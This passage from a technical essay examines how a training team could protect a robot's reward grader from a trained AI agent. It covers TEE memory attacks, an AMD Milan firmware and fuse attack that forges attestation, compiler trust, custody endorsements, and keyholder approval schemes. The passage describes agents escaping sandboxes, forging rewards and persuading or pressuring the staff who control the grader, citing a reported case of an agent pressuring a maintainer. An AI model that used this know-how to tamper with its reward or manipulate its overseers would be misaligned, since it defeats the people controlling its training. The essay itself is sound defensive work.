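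They reason that server TEEs belong in data centres, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. Intel says it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers protected up to 512 MB of memory, and that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to support 1 TB. The change also removed protection against altered and replayed memory.

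Critics object that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues add that such projects often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, though a $1,000 device is enough to carry one out. The Ritual engineer writes that ordinary attestation shows which code a machine loaded, but not who controls the machine or whether it is safe from tampering.

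Intel and AMD leave physical security to the operator, which is reasonable when a customer knows where its machines are. A team can provide that security by keeping the processor that runs its grader in a locked room and having its verifier accept only that processor. The manufacturers' position is harder to defend when customers accept any genuine processor, because a physical attack on one poorly secured machine anywhere in the world can then affect all of those customers.

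*CCX* (2026) reports that Arm's threat model for its TEE technology is broader and explicitly covers some physical attacks on memory, including probing. Arm's processors may still not resist an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues list Arm with Intel and AMD among the companies that have abandoned strong cryptographic protection of memory.

### A software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors

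An agent confined to software can't install an interposer, so a software-only attack is more relevant to it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one that extracted the factory secret from an AMD Milan processor. Milan, also sold as the EPYC 7003 series, was the first generation with SEV-SNP.

The attack requires full administrator control of the host computer and the ability to replace the firmware on its motherboard. On many servers, the remote-management controller can replace this firmware. With this access, the attack costs almost nothing, since it needs no special equipment and the researchers have published their code.

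As described earlier, an AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version. The chip derives a seed for each version v by repeatedly hashing the factory secret, or root seed. In simplified form:

s_255 = root seed

s_{v−1} = H(s_v)

Firmware version 10 receives s_10. An attacker who takes over that version can compute s_9 but not s_11, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. The attacker therefore can't sign reports as version 11.

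The scheme depends on keeping s_255 secret. In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in the way Milan loads encrypted firmware. AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number, which made reports from the vulnerable version recognisable. But the flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and Milan allows an administrator to reinstall old firmware. Shen and Qin used the flaw to run their own code on the security processor, in an attack they call MilanLaunchy.

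That gave them only the old version's seed. They then found that the fuses holding the root seed were protected against reading but not against writing. A second attack, BadFuse, uses this to recover the root seed. The attacker can then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. One form of BadFuse needs a restart for each of the seed's 256 bits, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per restart and would be hard to miss. The other form avoids this long series of restarts.

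AMD responded to the two parts separately. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that no action seems necessary on BadFuse because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy.

The reply is correct about the dependency, but it doesn't solve the problem. An administrator can still restore the old firmware, and BadFuse exposes the root seed, which had to stay out of reach for the 2021 mitigation to work.

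Shen and Qin tested the complete attack only on Milan. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. The researchers don't show whether BadFuse would work on these processors if an attacker found another way to run code on the security processor. Engineers can avoid the demonstrated attack by using a newer processor for the grader and configuring the verifier to reject all reports from Milan processors. Rejecting old firmware versions is not enough, since an attacker can put any version number in the forged report.

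Engineers have had better options against other software attacks. AMD fixed a flaw that let a local administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Attestation reports show whether the fix is installed, so a verifier can require it. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes a flaw that let an administrator interfere with the table that protects each virtual machine's memory. The flaw affects Milan and the two following generations.

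An attacker may not need to be an administrator. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how a malicious virtual machine could read secret memory from Intel's TDX software one bit at a time. An agent in a rented virtual machine on the grader's computer would be in a position to attempt this. Intel's advisory lists the consequence as limited information disclosure, but according to the assessment, even a partial leak of a cryptographic key can sometimes be enough to break it.

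Some attacks work without exposing any secret keys. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables that a host passes to a virtual machine to describe the machine's hardware. These tables can contain instructions that the machine's operating system runs, but the attestation measurement doesn't cover the tables. A malicious host could therefore insert code into the grader's virtual machine, and the machine would still produce a genuine attestation report. Engineers need to check that their measurement includes these tables.

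### Stronger designs and what they cost

Memory integrity checking stores a short code, computed with a secret key, beside each block of data. If someone alters the data, the code no longer matches. Intel says that its integrity mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM and is available on 5th-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Integrity checking doesn't solve the problem that TEE.fail exploits, because an attacker who only reads encrypted data doesn't cause a mismatch.

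Integrity codes also don't guarantee freshness, because an attacker who restores an old block together with its old code may pass the check. The processor can prevent this by giving each block a counter that changes with every write. If the encryption also used the counter, the same data would look different each time it was written, which would remove the pattern that TEE.fail relies on.

The processor has to protect the counters as well. One method arranges them in a tree, with a final value that never leaves the chip. If each 64-byte block of counters covers eight blocks below it, the extra storage is 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …, or about one seventh of the protected memory. That is about 73 MB for 512 MB of data and about 146 GB for 1 TB. A single read could require checks at eight levels of the tree in the smaller memory and twelve in the larger.

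A small protected memory would probably be enough for the workbench grader, since its image classifier doesn't need a terabyte, but it would be too small for a large network's training update. Hardware with this kind of memory is hard to get now that manufacturers have moved away from it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention putting the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed slot for an interposer. They consider this inflexible, and it limits how much memory a machine can have. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes a research design in which TEEs in both the processor and the memory authenticate the messages between them. This would require new memory hardware, and the memory would become part of the trusted computing base.

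None of these designs can be added to an existing server through an update. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) stated that fixing deterministic encryption would still require changing the encryption engine inside the processor.

Protecting a computer's working memory does not protect its permanent storage. Many machines use special flash chips with counters that should only go up, which lets the machine recognise an old copy of its saved data. *Hello Again* (2026) uses a custom interposer to attack this protection in Intel and AMD systems. On AMD systems, the attack works even if the flash chip has no flaw. The attack targeted the PIN that unlocks a Windows computer, not a server TEE, but a reward log that relied on the same kind of counter might be open to a similar attack, in which someone replaces the latest log with an older one.

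Tamper-responding modules erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. Banks use them, called hardware security modules, to protect payment keys. A typical module has sensors for abnormal temperature or voltage and a mesh of fine wires around its circuits. If somebody drills through the mesh, the module wipes its keys before the intruder can read them. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such devices, requires a complete protective envelope of this kind at its highest level.

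A module that only stores sk would be of limited use at the workbench. An intruder who controlled the host couldn't copy the key but could ask the module to sign a reward of 1. The grader therefore has to run inside the module, which must check the camera's signature on each frame before scoring it. A small classifier might fit, but a training GPU is much harder to enclose because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which is difficult to remove through an enclosure that keeps intruders out.

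False alarms are another drawback. If a power fault or a knock from the robot arm triggers the sensors, the grader loses its keys and training stops until an engineer installs new ones. Less sensitive sensors cause fewer interruptions but are more likely to miss an intruder.

Guarded sites use staff and physical barriers to keep attackers from installing interposers. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. These measures protect unmodified processors of any size, including GPUs, so they are the most practical defence for the training update today. They cost money for as long as the machines run, and they add the operator's staff to the trusted computing base. A distant customer also needs evidence that a machine is at the guarded site, and the reliability of that evidence depends on who issues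 statements about the machine's custody.

### What each kind of agent could reach

A software-confined agent can't use Battering RAM, WireTap or TEE.fail by itself. The Milan attack is the main concern at this level, but an agent would first have to escape its sandbox, take control of the host and gain the ability to replace the firmware. In the *BenchShield* incident described earlier, an agent gained administrator rights inside its sandbox, which did not give it control of the host. Engineers can make such an attack harder by running the grader on a separate computer from the agent's, keeping the remote-management controller on a network that the agent can't reach, and investigating every unexpected restart.

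BadRAM normally requires brief physical access to a memory module, but Shen and Qin note that software alone is sometimes enough for attacks of this kind. A locked case therefore may not prevent every attack labelled physical, and a team should check whether software on its own machines can rewrite the information stored on memory modules.

A physically acting agent has more options in principle. A robot arm on a fixed mount can't reach the server, but a mobile robot might. It would have to open the case and install a small device without setting off an alarm, and for TEE.fail it would also need control of the operating system. A robot with that much skill and freedom could more easily fool the camera. Physical attacks on the processor become attractive mainly when the scene is well protected and many rewards are still to come.

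An agent that can influence people could ask someone else to carry out the attack. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor, the helper needs only their own server and about $1,000 of equipment, and might never visit the building where training takes place. If the verifier accepts only the processor in the locked room, the agent needs help from someone who can enter that room or change the list of accepted processors.

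## The people and companies at the end of the trust chain

Even if nobody has stolen the workbench grader's keys and the arm can't fool its camera, several people and companies could produce a false reward that passes every check, because the checks depend on keys they hold or decisions they make.

| Who | How a false reward could pass | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's manufacturer | Certifying a key of its own as if it belonged to a real chip | The training team's list of known processors |
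| Whoever signs the firmware | Signing firmware that reports false measurements | Rebuilding the firmware from its source code |
| Suppliers and previous owners | Copying the chip's attestation key before delivery | Very little |
| The data-centre operator | Attaching an interposer, or letting someone in to do it | Seals, door records and inspections |
| Whoever sets the reference values | Approving a more lenient grader | A log of approved values |
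| Whoever writes and updates the grader | Adding a rule that accepts a false success | Code review and tests with known fakes |
| People whose ratings are the reward | Rating bad work highly | Second ratings by people the agent can't contact |

The camera's maker has similar power over signed frames. Any of these people can do damage without being dishonest. An engineer who approves a lenient grader because the agent's bug report sounded convincing does as much damage as one who approves it for a bribe.

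### Why the checking has to stop somewhere

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984) why more checking can't remove the need for trust. He described a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, with two hidden additions. When it compiled the login program, it inserted a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, but every new version of the compiler would still contain both additions.

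A corrupt compiler could also defeat the workbench's code measurements. If two engineers separately build the grader with the same corrupt compiler, they get the same measurement and the same hidden flaw, and attestation then confirms that the flawed grader is running.

David A. Wheeler later developed a partial remedy. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile that source again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler. A trap in only one of the two original compilers shows up as a difference. This works only if the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same trap and the computer doing the comparison reports the result correctly.

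Each check therefore replaces one assumption with another. Engineers have to stop adding checks at some point, but they can at least rely on assumptions that the agent would find hard to break.

### What the manufacturer controls

Anyone who relies on attestation from an Intel server must ultimately trust Intel's certificate authority. In its guide to TDX, Intel explains that a certificate chain ending at this authority shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the attestation report. Whoever controls the authority's private key could therefore certify a new key and use it to sign reports for any computer. Checking reports against a list of known processors would stop a careless forger, but Intel could also copy a listed processor's identity.

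The Ritual engineer's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship, though the engineer calls this speculative. Intel's guide describes how Intel handles the platform keys it receives when a server is registered. Before a server can produce attestations, its owner must send Intel a file containing these keys, encrypted so that Intel's registration service can read them. The service stores the file under direct registration but not under indirect registration, which requires the owner to send the file again with each certificate request. The certificate shows which method the owner used, so a verifier could insist on indirect registration. This would reduce what someone could later obtain from Intel, but wouldn't show whether Intel keeps any secrets from the factory.

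The engineer worries that a government could force both the chip maker and the cloud operator to cooperate. The essay's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The essay probably overstates what these letters can do, because US law limits them to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details. A government that wanted a signing key would presumably need a different kind of order. An agent is unlikely to have a government's help, but it might forge an official request, so the trusted computing base also includes the companies' procedures for checking requests.

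Firmware updates give the manufacturer continuing influence. Under Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel recovers from a security problem by adding newly signed components to the trusted computing base, which everyone involved has to install. A team that requires the latest firmware therefore accepts new code from Intel with each update.

Engineers can check such code if they can rebuild it from source. Intel publishes the source of its TDX loader, which loads the software that manages protected virtual machines, along with instructions for rebuilding it exactly. According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes the compiled firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source. Customers can confirm that they are running the firmware Google intended, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

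Even when a manufacturer issues a warning promptly, verifiers can receive it late. Verifiers need Intel's lists of revoked certificates and current firmware versions. Intel requires production systems to keep a local copy of these lists, which expires 30 days after download. A verifier that updates its copy only on the last day might accept a processor for almost a month after Intel has revoked its certificate, so the workbench's verifier should update its copy daily.

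The supply chain is harder to check. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, a user called Elod pointed out that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before it is installed, for instance if the chip is second-hand. The post is only a question and has no replies, but the concern follows from the attacks that need brief physical access. A factory reset is a partial answer. According to Intel's guide, it makes the processors establish new platform keys and requires a new registration. The team could reset the server on arrival, lock it away and accept only its new identity. This should make a previously copied attestation key useless, though it wouldn't repair a chip altered during manufacture.

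### Isolated execution, attestation and custody

The Ritual engineer argues that people confuse custody with isolated execution and attestation, which processor makers provide. Custody means physical control of the machine, including protection against tampering, and it depends on whoever runs the building.

An ordinary attestation does not show who has physical possession of the machine. The engineer explains that anyone can download Google's published firmware, run it on an Intel server in a basement, and produce an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. The processor does not measure which building it is in or who has opened the case.

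The essay's author works for a company that builds on TEEs, and acknowledges that the criticism applies to that company too. Intel's own documents support the essay's main claim, and Intel has little reason to exaggerate a limitation of its own product. Three Intel engineers, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), write in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that attestation evidence does not by itself identify who operates a machine. Intel's statement on interposer attacks also advises users to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

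Cloud companies can fill the gap by signing a statement that a machine is theirs. The table summarises the Ritual engineer's comparison of the three largest.

| Service | Who vouches for custody | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon, in the same signed document as the code measurement | No memory encryption, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
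| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, through its own certificates | The processor measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system |
| Google Cloud virtual machines | Nobody | An attestation doesn't show that the machine is Google's |

Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestations to its own machines when the essay appeared. It also offers Confidential Space, a more restricted service that issues tokens signed by Google.

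A reader objected that the essay spends its first half explaining why TEEs can't be trusted and its second half recommending a few large cloud companies. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, which a guarded data centre prevents. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a customer trusts the operator as well as the chip maker. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that a cloud company wouldn't order staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could destroy its business. This is a good reason to trust the company's management, but a weaker reason to trust a single technician whom an agent has deceived.

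### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a standard format for statements about custody. Each Intel server with SGX or TDX has an identifier, the PIID, which also appears in its attestation reports. An issuer, usually the server's owner or someone acting for the owner, signs

POE = Sign_issuer(PIID, owner's name, start date, end date)

The verifier checks the issuer's signature and the dates, then compares the PIID with the one in the attestation report. If they match exactly, it adds the owner's name to its results. The training team decides separately which owners to accept.

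Bronk and colleagues note that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its issuer, and that the team must find a reliable way to obtain the issuer's certificates. The format provides no way to revoke a single endorsement. Endorsements made with Intel's software expire after five years by default, but Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. When a server changes owners, they advise a factory reset, which gives the server a new PIID and makes all its old endorsements useless.

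The endorsement also contains only one claim about custody, the owner's name, so the team has to infer what the building, locks and guards are like from the owner's reputation. If a thief removed an endorsed server from its data centre, the endorsement would remain valid until it expired. An employee who stole the server's attestation key could forge reports that matched the endorsement. POE limits the places where a useful theft could happen to the sites of accepted owners.

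The system was still incomplete in October 2026. The format is a working draft from July 2026 that expires on 24 January 2027. The Ritual engineer wrote that the tools hadn't been released, but Intel has since released part of them. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, a forum moderator at Intel, announced the first version of a program that extracts the PIID from certificates and attestation reports. Extracting the PIID is a step towards creating an endorsement, but the announcement doesn't mention support for signing one. The draft describes how Intel's software creates and checks signed endorsements, so Intel presumably has more working software than it has released.

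The Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent to POE for AMD's SEV-SNP, which the workbench grader uses. The lack of one matters little to a team that owns its grader and accepts only that machine's processor. POE would be more useful to a team that rents servers it never sees.

A project called Proof of Cloud instead sends people to confirm that a particular machine is under a provider's control. The Ritual engineer doubts this can work at scale, since somebody has to check every processor. It may be practical for a team with a single grader.

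### Who decides what counts as the right grader

Whoever controls the reference value can change the reward without attacking any hardware, so the verifier's settings need protection too. Intel warns in a guide to its software for judging attestation reports that the software doesn't run in an SGX enclave by default. Either the computer it runs on needs protection, or the software should run in a protected virtual machine.

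Even when the verifier is protected, someone must decide which grader it should accept. For public safety filters, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes that researchers and users decide together which ones to accept, using shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks, since most casual users won't judge the code themselves. A training team that keeps its grader secret can't rely on an outside community, so the decision may fall to a few colleagues working to a deadline.

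Frequent updates make the reviewers' job harder. Repairing a grader can take many rounds, as it did in tests by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, and under attestation each repair would need a new reference value. After a dozen harmless updates, reviewers may stop reading closely. An update described as a correction for camera glare could also lower the classifier's threshold from 0.85 to 0.6, and honest attempts would still pass.

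Before approving an update, the reviewers could run the new grader on a collection of known fakes, including the photograph and the cardboard copy, and reject the update if the grader accepts any of them. Someone other than the grader's author should maintain the collection. If AI systems write part of the code, the team should also keep the agent being trained, and copies of it, away from the code and the collection.

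### How persuasive AI systems are

The best recent evidence on influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

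The AI systems faced increasingly capable opponents. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

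| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those in the human groups. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

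Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies in the first experiment averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Engineers could limit the length and frequency of messages the agent sends to people who control the grader. This would still leave the agent about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. Preventing contact altogether would be safer, but staff would lose a source of information about faults.

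In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* and Mint's *Why guardrails and constitutions aren't enough to stop rogue AI* describe the finding.

Neither source shows how often trained custodians would give in. The participants in the experiments were members of the public giving opinions, with no duty to protect anything. A custodian would have to break a rule or approve a specific change, and would have colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious. But an agent might have months to build trust instead of 14 minutes, and might know about the custodian's work and worries. The software maintainer is a single case, and the institute cautioned that its own test design had partly enabled the agent's behaviour.

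The experiments are more relevant to people whose ratings are the reward. A rater whose opinion has changed can give a false reward without breaking any rule. If the robot arm could add a written explanation to each attempt, training might improve the explanations instead of the work. At the workbench, raters should therefore see the tray and none of the agent's text. That isn't possible when the work itself is text, such as a business plan.

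### The arithmetic of shared control

A common defence is to require several people to approve each new reference value. Suppose five people each hold a key, the verifier accepts a new value only with three of their signatures, and the agent has a probability of 0.1 of persuading any one of them. This figure is purely illustrative. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least three yield is

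10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Requiring more signatures lowers this probability but slows honest changes. The table assumes that each keyholder has a 0.8 probability of being available within an hour.

| Signatures required | Probability that enough keyholders yield | Probability that enough are available within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.993 |
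| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.33 |

If there are five keys and only one signature is required, the agent can try to get it from any of five people, which is worse than having a single keyholder. Three signatures seem a good compromise with these numbers.

The calculation depends on independence, as it did for the five cameras. If one argument persuades either everyone or no one, the probability returns to 0.1, however many signatures the verifier requires. In reality, the keyholders' decisions would probably be partly independent. Suppose a fraction c of the agent's attempts use an argument that affects everyone alike, and the rest affect each person separately. The probability of success is then

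0.1c + 0.0086(1 − c)

If c is only 0.1, the result is about 0.018, twice the original figure. If c is 0.5, it is about 0.054. Colleagues who work for the same manager, read the same reports and want the same project to succeed could easily all believe the same false story. A team should therefore choose keyholders from different departments or organisations, and have each examine the evidence before hearing the others' opinions.

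If each attempt has a 0.0086 probability of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a probability of about 0.58 of succeeding at least once. The team can limit this risk by having keyholders report every suspicious approach and stopping training after the first report. The agent then has to persuade the first three people it approaches. The probability of this is 0.1³, or 0.001, if their decisions are independent. This rule takes little effort, but it works only if keyholders recognise the approach as suspicious and aren't afraid of raising a false alarm.

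### Procedures and their costs

Dividing duties prevents one person from making a change alone. One engineer writes the new grader, another rebuilds it and calculates its measurement, the keyholders approve the value, and someone else installs the program. An author who has been persuaded to tamper with the grader then also needs the reviewer to miss the problem. This requires more staff and slows the work, and a small team may not have enough people. Several organisations could also run the same grader and compare the rewards. The Ritual engineer notes that a single honest operator is then enough to detect a difference.

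Delayed updates give people time to reconsider. The verifier might wait three days after approval before accepting a new reference value, and any keyholder could cancel the update during that time. This helps when someone has used urgency to persuade the keyholders. But if the current grader has a serious bug and the robot arm makes 2,000 attempts a day, a three-day delay means 6,000 more attempts with unreliable rewards. The team should let any keyholder pause training immediately and apply the delay only to starting a new grader, though the arm and the training computers would sit idle until then.

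A public log makes secret approvals harder. If the team chains the entries with hashes, as FrameProv does with video frames, nobody can remove an approval unnoticed, and outside copies would expose a rewrite of the whole log. The verifier would accept a reference value only if it appeared in the log. The team can publish the measurement and still keep the grader's code secret, which it has good reason to do. Outsiders would then see that the grader had changed but couldn't judge whether the change was good. The log is useless unless someone regularly compares it with the approvals the team remembers giving. An agent that can read the log may also learn when to look for new weaknesses.

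Surprise inspections can find physical changes that no log records. An inspector might arrive without notice, check the server for interposers, compare the processor's identity with the one on file, and confirm that the camera still points at the tray. If an inspection happens on any given day with probability q, a device that stays in place for d days has a probability of discovery of

1 − (1 − q)^d

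assuming that the inspector would recognise it. With one inspection a month on average, q is 1/30. A device left in place for 30 days then faces a 64 per cent chance of discovery, but one left for a single day faces only about 3 per cent. Since an interposer can extract a key within a day, inspections need to come with numbered seals on the case and a record of who entered the room. They also interrupt training and use skilled staff. Each inspector is another person with access to the server, so the team should send inspectors in pairs and avoid announcing their names in any system the agent can read.
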